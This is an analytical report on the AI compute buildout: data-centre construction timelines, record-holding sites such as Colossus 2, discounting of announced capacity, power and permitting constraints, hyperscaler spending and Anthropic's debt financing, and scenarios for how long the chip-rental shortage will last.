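### From land to working chips

A builder starts by securing land and permits for construction, air pollution and water. It then needs a building, cooling and electrical equipment, and a power supply. Work on these three can go on at the same time, so only the slowest one matters:

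time to first working chips = permits + the longest of (building, equipment, power) + installation

Giga Energy, which builds data centres, estimates that construction takes 12 to 24 months and final testing 3 to 6 months. An executive at the chip company SambaNova says power and cooling equipment takes 18 to 24 months to arrive (Anthony, 2026, *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites*). SambaNova sells racks for existing buildings, so it benefits if new data centres seem slow to build.

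Suppose permits take 6 months, the building 12, equipment 18, a grid connection 36 and installation 5. If the building, equipment and grid connection proceed in parallel once the permits arrive, the first chips run after 6 + 36 + 5, or 47 months. If the builder instead uses gas turbines that are ready in 12 months, equipment becomes the slowest part and the total falls to 29 months. Ordering the equipment on the first day, before the permits arrive, cuts the total to 23 months, but the builder may end up with equipment for a site it can't use. Putting up the building faster would save no time in any of these cases, because something else always finishes at least as late.

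SpaceXAI went through these stages even faster at Colossus 2. It began clearing land beside an existing building in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. By September it had installed 121 chillers and was setting up gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster. The first 110,000 GPUs were running by mid-October, less than eight months after clearing began. Large sites grow in phases, and by June 2026 the computing equipment at Colossus 2 could draw 946 megawatts.

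### How long a gigawatt takes

Epoch AI estimates that builders can finish a gigawatt-scale site in about 2.1 years. It dates the start from permits or from satellite images of cleared land. It estimates the first day of operation by adding 150 days to the date the roof is complete, to allow for fitting out the building and connecting the racks. If images show no cooling or power equipment by then, it moves the estimate to the date when they do. The last milestone is 1 gigawatt of total power, which it often infers from the number and size of the cooling units. Epoch AI reports that seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in the permit.

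Satellite images show less reliably whether chips are switched on. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that 0.6 GW was running at Abilene in Texas, the first site of OpenAI's Stargate project. Oracle then implied in a post that the computing equipment was drawing only 0.2 GW, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) halved the estimate to 0.3 GW.

Three sites that have since passed 1 GW give a rough check on the two-year figure. Colossus 2 took 13 to 16 months. Amazon's New Carlisle site took 17 or 18 months, counting from the September 2024 start date reported in DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025). Abilene took up to two and a half years. The average is a little under two years, but it leaves out slower projects that haven't finished. Two years is therefore a fair estimate for a well-run project but too short for a typical one.

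### The largest sites since 2024

The table shows some of the sites that have held the record for computing capacity. Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus also held it briefly.

| Date | Largest site | Capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
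| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.11 million |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.48 million |

Epoch AI fitted a line to the records up to May 2026 and found growth of 3.3× a year, a doubling every 7 months. When it randomly varied the estimates within their likely errors, the rate ranged from 2.3× to 5.1×. The table includes later records, and growth from its first row to its last is also 3.3× a year. The power record has doubled more slowly, every 10 months, because newer chips do more work per watt. Colossus 2 now holds the power record too, with 1,246 megawatts of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI.

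The record will probably grow much more slowly than the trend for most of 2027. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Colossus 2 should reach 1.82 million H100e in early 2027, 24% more than now, while the trend would give a 2.7-fold increase by the end of September 2027. Epoch AI then expects the record to rise to 2.0 million at Google's Goodnight site in October, 3.5 million at QTS Cedar Rapids in November and 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion in January 2028.

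Epoch AI calls this a return to trend, but even the last figure is somewhat below the trend line. That line rises from 93,000 H100e in August 2024 to about 5.3 million in January 2028, so Hyperion would be about four months behind. The gap in power is wider. Doubling every 10 months from 1,246 megawatts gives about 3,070 megawatts by January 2028, but the most Epoch AI projects for any site in early 2028 is 1,925 megawatts, at New Carlisle.

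These dates could also slip. In June Epoch AI expected QTS Cedar Rapids to have 990,000 H100e by mid-November 2026, which would have made it the third-largest site in the world, but in late November it wasn't among the top five. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, updated on 27 November, projects that the site will have 5.24 million H100e in the last quarter of 2029. Three weeks earlier Epoch AI had expected the finished site to be smaller and to be completed in 2028. The January 2028 figure may still hold for an earlier stage, but Hyperion would have to go from nothing to 3.7 million H100e in 13 months, about as long as Colossus 2 took to reach 1.48 million.

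The world's capacity can keep growing during a pause in the record, because many medium-sized sites can still open. Colossus 2 accounts for only 8% of the power of the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks. The pause matters more to a developer that wants to do a very large training run in one place.

### Discounting announcements

An announced gigawatt can be anything from a press release to a building full of working chips. Five stages are worth separating, each with its own evidence:

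- Announced: a company has named a size and a date.
- Permitted: local authorities have approved the buildings and any generators.
- Under construction: satellite images show cleared land, foundations or roofs.
- Powered: the site has working cooling and a live grid connection or turbines.
- In use: the owner reports running chips, or their heat shows in thermal images.

In April 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had already passed its goal of securing 10 GW in the United States by 2029. Six days earlier, Epoch AI had put the power in use at the seven Stargate sites at 0.3 GW. Both statements can be true, because a company can secure capacity by signing a contract for a site where nothing has been built yet.

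Even careful forecasts of data centre growth need to be adjusted downwards. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) named five sites that would probably pass 1 GW of total power in 2026. The table compares those dates with later estimates, with the computing equipment's power multiplied by 1.2 to 1.4 to include cooling and other losses.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Outcome |
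|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | passed in February or March |
| Colossus 2 | February | passed between April and mid-June |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March (borderline) | 0.8–0.9 GW in late November |
| Prometheus | May | 0.8–0.9 GW in late November |
| Abilene | July | passed by early November |

All five were forecast to pass 1 GW by the end of July, but only two certainly had. Colossus 2, the middle case, took one and a half to two times as long as forecast, measured from the forecast date. Some of the apparent delay may come from errors in the estimates, since Fairwater Atlanta and Prometheus are close enough to 1 GW that either could have passed it.

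Epoch AI's forecasts from June 2026 were more accurate. Epoch expected six sites to have a combined 5.65 million H100e by mid-November, and by the end of that month they had at least 4.85 million, or 86% of the forecast. Four of the six had reached their projected size. Prometheus had barely grown since May and QTS Cedar Rapids was late, but Colossus 2 was far enough ahead of schedule to make up for much of the shortfall. A forecast a few months ahead is therefore fairly reliable for a group of sites already under construction, but much less reliable for any one of them.

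For a longer forecast, an analyst can weight each site by its stage. The Stargate sites add up to about 9.6 GW, nearly all of it due by the end of 2028:

- Abilene, with 1.2 GW planned, is almost complete.
- Four sites with 5.9 GW are under construction.
- The New Mexico site, with 2.2 GW, has lost its planned gas supply.
- Lordstown in Ohio, with at most 0.3 GW, had little to show beyond cleared land in spring.

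Suppose the four sites under construction each have a 70% chance of being finished on time, New Mexico has 25% and Lordstown has none:

1.2 + 0.7 × 5.9 + 0.25 × 2.2 = 5.9 GW

If the chances are 50% and 10% instead, the total is 4.4 GW. These chances are guesses, but the results are 46% to 61% of the plan. That is close to Goldman Sachs' estimate, reported in The Week's *Data centers* (2026), that only half of planned capacity may get built in the near term.

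Owners sometimes say a data centre has reached a given capacity before it has. Elon Musk said that Colossus 2 had reached 1 gigawatt when a satellite image showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Plans also move between companies. OpenAI dropped an expansion of Abilene and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 megawatts, so adding OpenAI's old announcement to Microsoft's new one would count the same capacity twice.

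### Whether power is the limit in the United States

The United States generates enough electricity in total for AI. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimated in late 2025 that the country's AI data centres would need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027, or up to about 5% of its average generation. That forecast now looks low, because on current trends the chips sold worldwide by the end of 2026 would need up to 57 GW. If 72% of them are in the United States, they would need up to 41 GW there, or 7% of generation. If chip sales keep growing 2.5× a year and efficiency 1.4×, the country would have to supply up to another 34 GW in 2027, equal to about 20 more sites the size of Colossus 2.

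Getting that much power to particular places on time is the harder problem. The median wait for a new power plant to get permission to connect to the grid has risen from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in*. SemiAnalysis calculates that the grid's spare capacity is already close to zero and will be negative by 2027.

A Duke University study found that about 100 GW of new demand could connect soon without new power plants or lines, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. This estimate differs from SemiAnalysis's because the two refer to different hours of the year. SemiAnalysis counts the capacity left when demand is highest, after subtracting a safety reserve. The Duke figure depends on data centres cutting their use at those times, when air conditioning use is high, and using the spare capacity available the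 rest of the time.

Epoch AI describes such arrangements as requiring large cuts in power use during 1% to 5% of the year, or 88 to 438 hours. A site that shut down completely for 1% of the year would lose about 1% of its output, and batteries or generators could cover part of that. The loss is small compared with the gain from connecting a year earlier, since by Cape Fear Advisors' figures a gigawatt on a five-year contract earns $9.7 to $18.7 billion a year. But these arrangements need the utility's agreement, and they don't help where the local line or substation is too small.

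Builders can also generate their own electricity. At least three of the seven Stargate sites plan to use on-site gas plants, which *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) describes as the main way to bypass the grid. But large turbines are scarce. Kaufman (2025) reported that GE Vernova, the leading American manufacturer, had roughly a decade of orders to fill. Builders can use smaller turbines and engines instead. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* forecasts that various kinds of gas machines will supply most of the new power for two to five years. It also describes how the pace is straining supply chains and the workforce. Abilene alone had about 3,000 workers on site in July 2025.

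On-site gas power still needs approval. The civil rights group NAACP and two environmental law groups sued xAI in April 2026, alleging that it was running turbines for its Memphis data centres without permits. The state regulator confirmed 46 temporary turbines, and Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted 59 in satellite images from May. When the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut them down, xAI replied that the data centres couldn't function without them. Colossus 2, one of those data centres, holds about 3.5% of all the AI compute sold by September 2026, so one court order could noticeably reduce world supply.

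In New Mexico, state regulators blocked a gas pipeline meant for the Stargate site. Oracle responded with a force majeure notice, which protects a company financially when events outside its control delay a project.

Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think (*AI energy use*). That has held so far for the richest builders: three sites passed 1 GW in 2026, two of them using on-site gas. The argument is less convincing for 2027, because the workarounds that served a few large sites would have to work for dozens at once, all relying on the same turbine makers, electricians and regulators. Power probably won't stop growth, but it could easily delay a large share of planned sites by six months to a year.

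### Local opposition and the November elections

Opponents of data centres complain about electricity prices, water and noise, and they have begun to win. Lordstown has banned future data centres. Google halted work on two sites in Finland after a local outcry led to an environmental review, and permits are holding up a Microsoft project in Michigan, according to The Week.

The US elections in November 2026 added to this risk, mostly at state and local level. Compute Forecast's *US Midterms 2026, Part 1* (2026) estimates that 46 to 70 GW of planned capacity in seven states, more than half of it in Texas, could now face cancellation or delays beyond 2030. Compute Forecast sells advice to the industry, and many of those projects might have failed anyway.

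Compute Forecast considers projects already under construction much safer. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so most of the sites running by the end of 2028 have to be under construction by the end of 2026. The elections should therefore have little effect on supply in 2027 and 2028, but could have a large effect from 2029.

### China

China is short of AI chips rather than electricity. The same 30 GW would be only 2.5% of its generation. At the end of 2025 it had about 10% of the world's AI compute, and those chips needed around 3 GW, or 0.25% of the electricity it generates, compared with 3.6% in the United States. Even if Chinese chips used twice as much energy for the same work, the share would be 0.5%.

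China's largest sites are still small. Alibaba's Zhangbei site had about 130,000 H100e in January 2026, and Huawei's Horinger site has roughly 105,000, so each has less than a tenth of the capacity of Colossus 2. Cheap and plentiful power lets China run less efficient chips, and would let it expand quickly if it could make or import more chips. Until then, new power plants will add hardly anything to its AI capacity, while in the United States an earlier grid connection can let owners use chips they have already bought.

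## Judging whether the money can keep up

A developer that has found a site, power and a supplier of chips still has to pay for them. How fast buyers can add computing depends on two growth rates:

growth in compute bought = growth in chip spending × growth in price-performance

Epoch AI found that capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle grew about 70% a year from spring 2023 to early 2026. Computing speed per dollar improved 49% a year. Together, these rates would increase the compute bought by about 2.5× a year (1.70 × 1.49), which matches the growth in compute sold since 2024. For compute bought to grow 4× a year, as OpenAI's capacity did in 2024 and 2025, spending would have to grow 2.7× a year (4 ÷ 1.49).

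The match is partly luck. The formula is based on growth in chip spending, but the 70% covers everything the five companies build or buy. Using it is valid only if chips keep the same share of that spending, and their share has risen. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide spending on AI chips grew 2.7× a year from early 2023 to late 2025, with much of the rise in the rush of 2023.

The share of spending that goes to servers and networking could also fall, for example if buildings and power equipment get more expensive. Alphabet put about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter of 2026 into servers and networking and 35% into data centres. If the servers and networking share dropped to 55% in a year when total spending grew 70%, spending on them would grow only 44%, and the amount of compute bought would grow about 2.1×.

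Capital spending is also an imperfect proxy because Amazon's total includes robots and satellites, and companies lease many sites that others pay to build. Meta, for example, will pay for only 20% of two projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, then rent them.

### Spending against cash flow

Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in before investment. Subtracting capital spending gives free cash flow. The table combines figures from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) with free cash flow figures from 第一财经's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026). The spending column includes some long leases that are not deducted from free cash flow.

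| Company | Capital spending, Q3 2026 | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | −$33.5 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |
| **Total** | **$210 billion** | **−$26 billion** | **$720–740 billion** |

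The four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, so this year's plans imply growth of 71% a year, in line with Epoch AI's trend. A forecast in IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) implies about $440 billion for the four plus Oracle in 2025. Ehsan's *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (2026) reports that the same five spent $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

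Over those nine months their operating cash flow was $542.9 billion, so spending exceeded it for the first time in data going back to 2011. Epoch AI had projected that this would happen around the third quarter, since cash flow was growing only 23% a year. At Alphabet and Meta, spending overtook cash flow three to four quarters earlier than their own trends implied. One-off costs explain part of this, but Alphabet's free cash flow would have been negative even without the $5.2 billion EU fine it paid that quarter.

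Spending more than operating cash flow is not a crisis in itself. Amazon also did so in 2021 and 2022, according to Calcbench's *The Stunning Capex of AI Hyperscalers in Context* (2026). But from here on, if spending grows faster than cash flow, the companies will have to fund the difference from savings, borrowing, new shares or smaller payments to shareholders. They have already used much of the last option by cutting share buybacks by 83% to $13.6 billion.

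The estimate of how much outside money might be needed in 2027 starts from the nine-month figures, which come to $743 billion of spending and $724 billion of cash flow at a yearly rate. If cash flow grows another 23%, it reaches $890 billion. The last column of the table uses price-performance gains of 33% to 49%, to allow for a smaller gain from Nvidia's Rubin chips.

| Growth in capital spending | Spending in 2027 | Gap to fill | Growth in compute bought |
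|---|---|---|---|
| 1.37× | $1.0 trillion | $130 billion | 1.8–2.0× |
| 1.7× | $1.3 trillion | $370 billion | 2.3–2.5× |
| 2.7× | $2.0 trillion | $1.1 trillion | 3.6–4.0× |

The first row matches Fitzgerald's view that the four largest spenders will probably spend a combined trillion dollars in 2027. Scenarica's *The Crossover* reports that Morgan Stanley projected $570 billion of AI-related bond sales by all borrowers in 2026. The gap in the middle row is about two thirds of that, and the gap in the last row is twice as much. Lenders could plausibly fund the trend, but 4× growth in the world's purchases would need a far larger market than today's.

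Savings do little to change this. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Meta has over $82 billion in cash and securities and lost only $2.1 billion in the third quarter. If its spending grew 70% in 2027 and its cash flow 23%, the shortfall would be about $77 billion, enough to use up nearly the whole reserve in one year.

The five companies have also made more than $3 trillion of commitments for future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*. About $1.3 trillion of this is for future leases, according to 凤凰网's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). Dividing the total by a year's capital spending would be misleading, because some leases run for 30 years and some commitments have nothing to do with data centres. The commitments make it harder to cut spending suddenly, because a company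 that stops building still owes the money.

### Borrowing against Anthropic's rent

AI developers can't fund their computing from profits, so they rely on other companies' credit. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing sites and chips for Anthropic. Anthropic announced the plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was under $9 billion.

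The larger part is $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems. A company created for this deal borrows the money from investors, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the debt. Cape Fear Advisors notes in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* that the debt is therefore on that company's books, not Anthropic's. An analyst who looks only at Anthropic's own borrowing would miss it.

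The lenders fall into three groups:

- A1 lent $6 billion at 1 percentage point above the yield on US government bonds.
- A2 lent $24 billion at 5.75%.
- B lent $4.5 billion at 8.5%, and gets repaid only after A1 and A2.

Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, backs the $30 billion from A1 and A2. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. Broadcom then covers what A1 and A2 are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. The table shows who would lose money after a sale if the full $34.5 billion were outstanding, ignoring interest and costs.

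| Racks sell for | B lenders lose | Broadcom pays | A1 and A2 lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $33 billion | $1.5 billion | nothing | nothing |
| $20 billion | $4.5 billion | $10 billion | nothing |
| nothing | $4.5 billion | $29 billion | $1 billion |

The real amounts should be smaller, because lenders release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, and Anthropic will have repaid some of it by the time the last racks are running. The main danger for A1 and A2 is that Broadcom and Anthropic get into financial trouble at the same time.

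The A2 rate is 2.75 percentage points below the B rate, which comes to $660 million a year on $24 billion. That gap is an upper limit on what Broadcom's promise is worth to the A2 lenders. They would accept a lower rate than the B lenders even without the promise, because they are repaid first.

The gap also doesn't measure the chance that Anthropic will default. If B lenders expected to lose everything in a default and A2 lenders expected to lose nothing, the gap would compensate B lenders for a default risk of about 2.5% a year. The implied risk would be higher if lenders expected to recover some of their money, and lower if they wanted extra interest for uncertainty.

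The other $15.2 billion pays for five data centres with 1.43 GW of computing power. Developers build them and lease them to Fluidstack, a cloud company that supplies the space to Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying, Fluidstack would still owe the rent. If Fluidstack then failed to pay, Google would cover part of the lenders' losses, on terms that differ by site.

If the tenant at Lake Mariner in New York misses rent, Google can either pay it and take over the lease or pay to end the lease. Google's support for each building starts only when that building's lease does, so the developer, TeraWulf, bears the risk of late construction. Even with this support, lenders charge 7.75%, more than the rate on A2-rated loans for chips, although chips become outdated much sooner than buildings.

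### Why lenders might keep paying, and why they might stop

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Investors put $4.5 billion behind Anthropic without help from Broadcom, and agreed to much of the financing before Anthropic's revenue rose from about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. Microsoft's latest results support this view. It lowered its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies delivered computing capacity late, not because it lacked money. It also holds $677 billion of signed contracts for future revenue.

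The deal's backers want to repeat it for more than 20 GW through 2028. At the first deal's prices, 20 GW would cost about $690 billion for chips and $210 billion for buildings, or 18 times what lenders have provided so far. If Broadcom backed the same share of the chips, it would be promising up to $580 billion, compared with the roughly $20 billion of AI chips it sold in 2025. One successful deal is good evidence that investors will fund the next few deals, but weak evidence that they will fund 20 GW.

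Supplier guarantees also spread risk less widely than they seem to. A slump that stopped Anthropic from paying would probably reduce Broadcom's chip sales too, so Broadcom would have to pay just as its own income fell. Until then, the guarantee raises those sales, which makes demand look stronger than it would be if customers had to borrow on their own credit.

Chips are poor collateral for a long loan. If the racks lose value at the rate price-performance improves, and Anthropic repays an equal share of the debt each year for five years, then after two years it would owe $20.7 billion on racks worth $15.5 billion. The racks would be worth less than the debt until about the fourth year. Old chips hold their value better during a shortage, as the rise in H100 rents showed, but that protection disappears when the shortage ends.

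The same uncertainty affects reported profits. Companies spread the cost of an asset over its expected life, and Alphabet generally assumes six years for servers. If it spends 65% of a $200 billion budget on servers and the rest on buildings that last 20 years, it deducts about $25 billion a year from profit. If the servers last only three years, the deduction is $47 billion. Today's profits therefore can't show whether companies are overinvesting, because they depend on a guess about how long the chips will earn money.

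OpenAI is the harder case for lenders. It planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, twice the $25 billion of annualised revenue it had reached by February. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI's revenue was roughly flat in autumn 2026, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. A couple of flat months don't show that demand for AI has stalled, since Anthropic's revenue had kept rising into the third quarter. But if OpenAI's sales stayed flat while its compute bill kept tripling every year, investors would have to cover the entire increase.

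Shareholders are already less patient. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% after its third-quarter results, and Meta's fell 7% even though its revenue beat forecasts. 第一财经 reports that S&P Global expects six large builders, including SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. They would therefore need investors' support for longer than any of the deals has been tested so far.

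The large companies can probably finance about 2× to 2.5× growth in compute in 2027, and supply will limit some of them before money does. Money is more likely to become the limit for developers that depend on guarantees, or if the world's purchases grow 4× a year.

### What a fall in funding would do to the shortage

A fall in funding would reduce demand for chips before it reduced supply. Developers that pay for computing with investors' money would give up short-term rentals and raise prices for users whose subscriptions they now subsidise. Chips already on order would keep arriving, so rental prices could drop quickly, as they did in 2024.

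The stock of chips would keep growing even if spending fell sharply. In the earlier projection, buyers add 33 million H100e in 2026, bringing the stock to 53 million by the end of the year. If chip spending halved in 2027 while price-performance improved 49%, buyers would add another 25 million and the stock would grow 47%. If spending stayed flat, the stock would grow 94%, compared with about 160% on the current trend. The shortage would ease only if demand at current prices grew more slowly than the stock.

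The relief might not last, because memory makers would delay equipment for their new factories and developers would drop sites that were waiting for power. Factories and sites take years to build, so the effect on supply would appear well after rents fell. If AI use had kept growing in the meantime, buyers could face a second shortage with fewer factories and powered sites than without the cut.

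## Forecasting how long the shortage will last

The shortage will end when the chips in operation can supply all the computing that users want at normal prices. Normal prices are rents that fall as chips improve, by about a third a year at the rate Epoch AI reports. Forecasting the end means projecting supply and demand separately and finding the year they meet.

### From demand to rents

The forecast takes four steps. First, project how fast serving capacity will grow (c times a year). Then project how fast demand for tokens will grow if scarcity doesn't push up prices (d). Next, allow for efficiency, the yearly rise in the number of tokens that the same computing can produce (e). Finally, let rents rise or fall until demand equals capacity:

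gap next year = gap this year × d ÷ (c × e)

rent ÷ normal rent = gap^(1 ÷ elasticity)

The gap is the demand for computing at normal prices divided by capacity. In late 2026, rents were about 1.5 times what better chips alone would imply. With a price elasticity of demand of 1.2, the gap was 1.5^1.2, or 1.63, so at normal prices users would have wanted 63% more computing than they could get.

The simplest forecast ignores efficiency gains. In May, Epoch AI put demand growth at about 10× a year and capacity growth at 3.4×. At those rates, the ratio of demand to capacity grows about 2.9× each year (10 ÷ 3.4) and 75-fold in four years. Efficiency gains of about 2.9× a year would stop it from growing.

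Demand can't grow 10× a year for long if prices stay fixed. Generative AI revenue was roughly $180 billion a year in mid-2026. At constant prices, tenfold annual growth would raise that to $18 trillion in two years and $180 trillion in three, which is more than the world's annual output. Epoch AI's 10× figure comes from tokens that companies served while prices were falling, so it better describes how demand grows when prices fall along with costs. The other two scenarios use it that way.

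The same data give a rough estimate of efficiency. Tokens served grew about 10× in a year (plausibly 5× to 14×) while capacity grew 2.6×, so each unit of capacity served about 3.8 times as many tokens (1.9 to 5.4). Smaller models, reuse of stored text and a shift of chips from research to serving could all have contributed. But tokens served don't include unmet demand, so the starting gap has to be estimated from rents.

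### Three scenarios to 2030

The table starts from the 2026 gap of 1.63. Where a cell lists four rates, they are for 2027, 2028, 2029 and 2030.

| | Plain | Slow relief | Early glut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand growth | 10× a year | 10×, 7×, 5×, 4× | 4×, 7×, 7×, 7× |
| Capacity growth | 3.4× a year | 2.5×, 2.2×, 1.9×, 1.7× | 1.9×, 1.4×, 1.4×, 1.6× |
| Efficiency growth | none | 3.8× a year | 3.8× a year |
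| Rent ÷ normal rent, end of 2027 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| End of 2028 | 9.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| End of 2029 | 22 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| End of 2030 | 55 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

For slow relief in 2027, the gap becomes 1.63 × 10 ÷ (2.5 × 3.8), or 1.72. Raising that to the power 1 ÷ 1.2 gives a rent of 1.6 times normal. The capacity rates assume that chip spending rises by about 60% in 2027 and by a third in 2028, then levels off. The shortage starts to ease in 2028 and lasts until about the end of 2029. By 2030 there is a surplus, though builders would probably anticipate it and cut back.

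In the early glut scenario, investors lose patience in 2027. Chip spending stays flat that year because companies have already placed their orders, then halves in 2028. Rents drop below normal within a year. Demand then recovers, and by 2030 it is almost as high as in the slow relief scenario. There are far fewer chips to meet it, so a second shortage begins that is slightly worse than the one in 2026.

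The forecast is most sensitive to demand growth. If growth is a quarter lower each year than in the slow relief scenario, the shortage ends in mid-2028. If it is a quarter higher, rents are still 40% above normal at the end of 2030. The same proportional error in capacity would matter just as much, but next year's capacity is easier to predict than next year's demand because much of it is already under construction. Elasticity has a smaller effect. Raising it from 1.2 to 1.8 delays the end of the shortage by about half a year, because the same high rents then correspond to a larger gap between demand and capacity.

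### When frontier developers run out of other users' chips

The scenarios treat the world's chips as one pool, but frontier developers have been taking a growing share of it. Josh You of Epoch AI argues that this can last only a few years:

share after t years = share today × (developers' growth ÷ world growth)^t

In You's illustration, the two leading developers start with 20% of the world's AI compute. If their compute grows 4× a year and the world's grows 3×, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can't grow much faster than total production.

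The date depends on a small difference between two large growth rates, one for developers' compute and one for the world's. The world's compute grew 2.6× in the year to September 2026. If that rate continues, developers whose compute grows 4× a year would double their share of the total in 1.6 years, while those growing 3× a year would take 4.8 years. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that means 12 GW, its power would grow 2.5× a year and its compute about 3.5×, which would double its share in 2.3 years.

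The developers will probably reach a limit well before 100%, because many of the other chips already earn good money in other uses. About half of Meta's, for example, are used to choose posts and advertisements. To keep growing 4× a year after that, the developers would need the world's spending on chips and data centres to grow about 2.7× a year. You's estimate starts from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, almost 1% of world output. Two years of such growth would take spending to about $7 trillion, which You thinks is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

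While frontier developers' share of the world's compute is rising, they can add capacity faster than the world does, and other users feel more of the shortage. Once that share stops rising, growth in the developers' capacity slows to the world's rate. Customers of the best models could then face tighter limits while chips become easier for everyone else to get.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

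In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by the end of the decade, with compute growing about 4× a year. Extrapolating from GPT-4 at that rate gives 5.3 × 10^26 FLOP for July 2025, close to the estimated 5 × 10^26 used for Grok 4. The same rate gives 3.8 × 10^27 for December 2026. No developer has disclosed a run near that size, but the study estimated what would be possible, and Colossus 2 could complete such a run in about 37 days. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP lasting 8.6 months would need about 11 million H100e, roughly twice what Epoch AI now projects for Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029. A run that large is still possible by 2030, but probably only if it is spread across several sites.

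Exponential View argued in late 2024 that generative AI would not cause a compute crunch. This forecast looked right for about a year because GPU rental prices kept falling until October 2025. By March 2026, half the providers SemiAnalysis asked had no H100s or H200s left to rent.

Forecasters who expected a glut made a similar mistake. After H100 rental prices collapsed in 2024, most people in the market thought Blackwell chips would lower prices further. Instead, a one-year H100 contract cost 38% more in March 2026 than in October 2025. The Blackwell chips arrived, but the forecasters hadn't foreseen how many tokens agents would use.

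Even Micron, which profits when memory is scarce, underestimated how fast demand would grow. Between December 2025 and June 2026, it moved its forecast for the end of the shortage from "beyond 2026" to "beyond 2027".

Epoch AI's May 2026 warning that a crunch was near has been accurate so far. Its growth rates imply that rents would rise 57% relative to normal in six months. Between May and November, rents for new B200 contracts of up to a year rose 50% to 60%, also relative to normal. The match is this close partly by luck, because the calculation leaves out efficiency gains and probably understates demand, and these errors offset each other.

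### What forecasters expect now

TrendForce has the most detailed forecast from a source that doesn't sell memory. It expects contract prices for ordinary DRAM to level off in the second half of 2027 and fall in 2028, according to 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026). It expects the first broad fall in the first quarter of 2028, according to GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026). In TrendForce's pessimistic case, prices start to fall in the last quarter of 2027, according to DoNews' *DRAM需求不确定性上升，2027下半年价格或转跌* (2026).

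TrendForce bases this forecast mainly on weaker demand. Buyers are rethinking their plans for 2027 and 2028 because US politics may slow data centre construction, Nvidia may change how it helps finance smaller cloud companies, and export rules are redirecting chips and rentals. Memory makers also keep adding capacity.

*내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (권, 2026) reports that some Chinese cloud companies have already cut their orders for server DRAM, but North American buyers bought the freed supply. Flash memory, which is used for storage, has no comparable group of buyers to absorb cut orders, and TrendForce expects its price to start falling in early 2027.

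Even if DRAM prices fell in 2028, they would still be high, because they are forecast to rise further first. TrendForce's quarterly forecasts, reported in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), add up to a further rise of 8% to 31% during 2027. Another research firm, Counterpoint, expects prices to stabilise sooner, around mid-2027. HBM prices may move differently from those of ordinary DRAM. TrendForce's 2027 range for HBM4 works out at $24 to $44 per gigabyte, below Bernstein's forecast of $53.

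Expensive memory could also limit how much computing cloud companies get for their money. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast in August that their capital spending would rise 98% in 2026, with 47% of the total going to memory, and another 50% in 2027, with 68% going to memory. For every $100 spent in 2025, that leaves $105 for everything else in 2026 and $95 in 2027. The 2027 share looks too high, since Morgan Stanley puts it at a little over half, but the forecast shows how spending could grow faster than the number of chips it buys.

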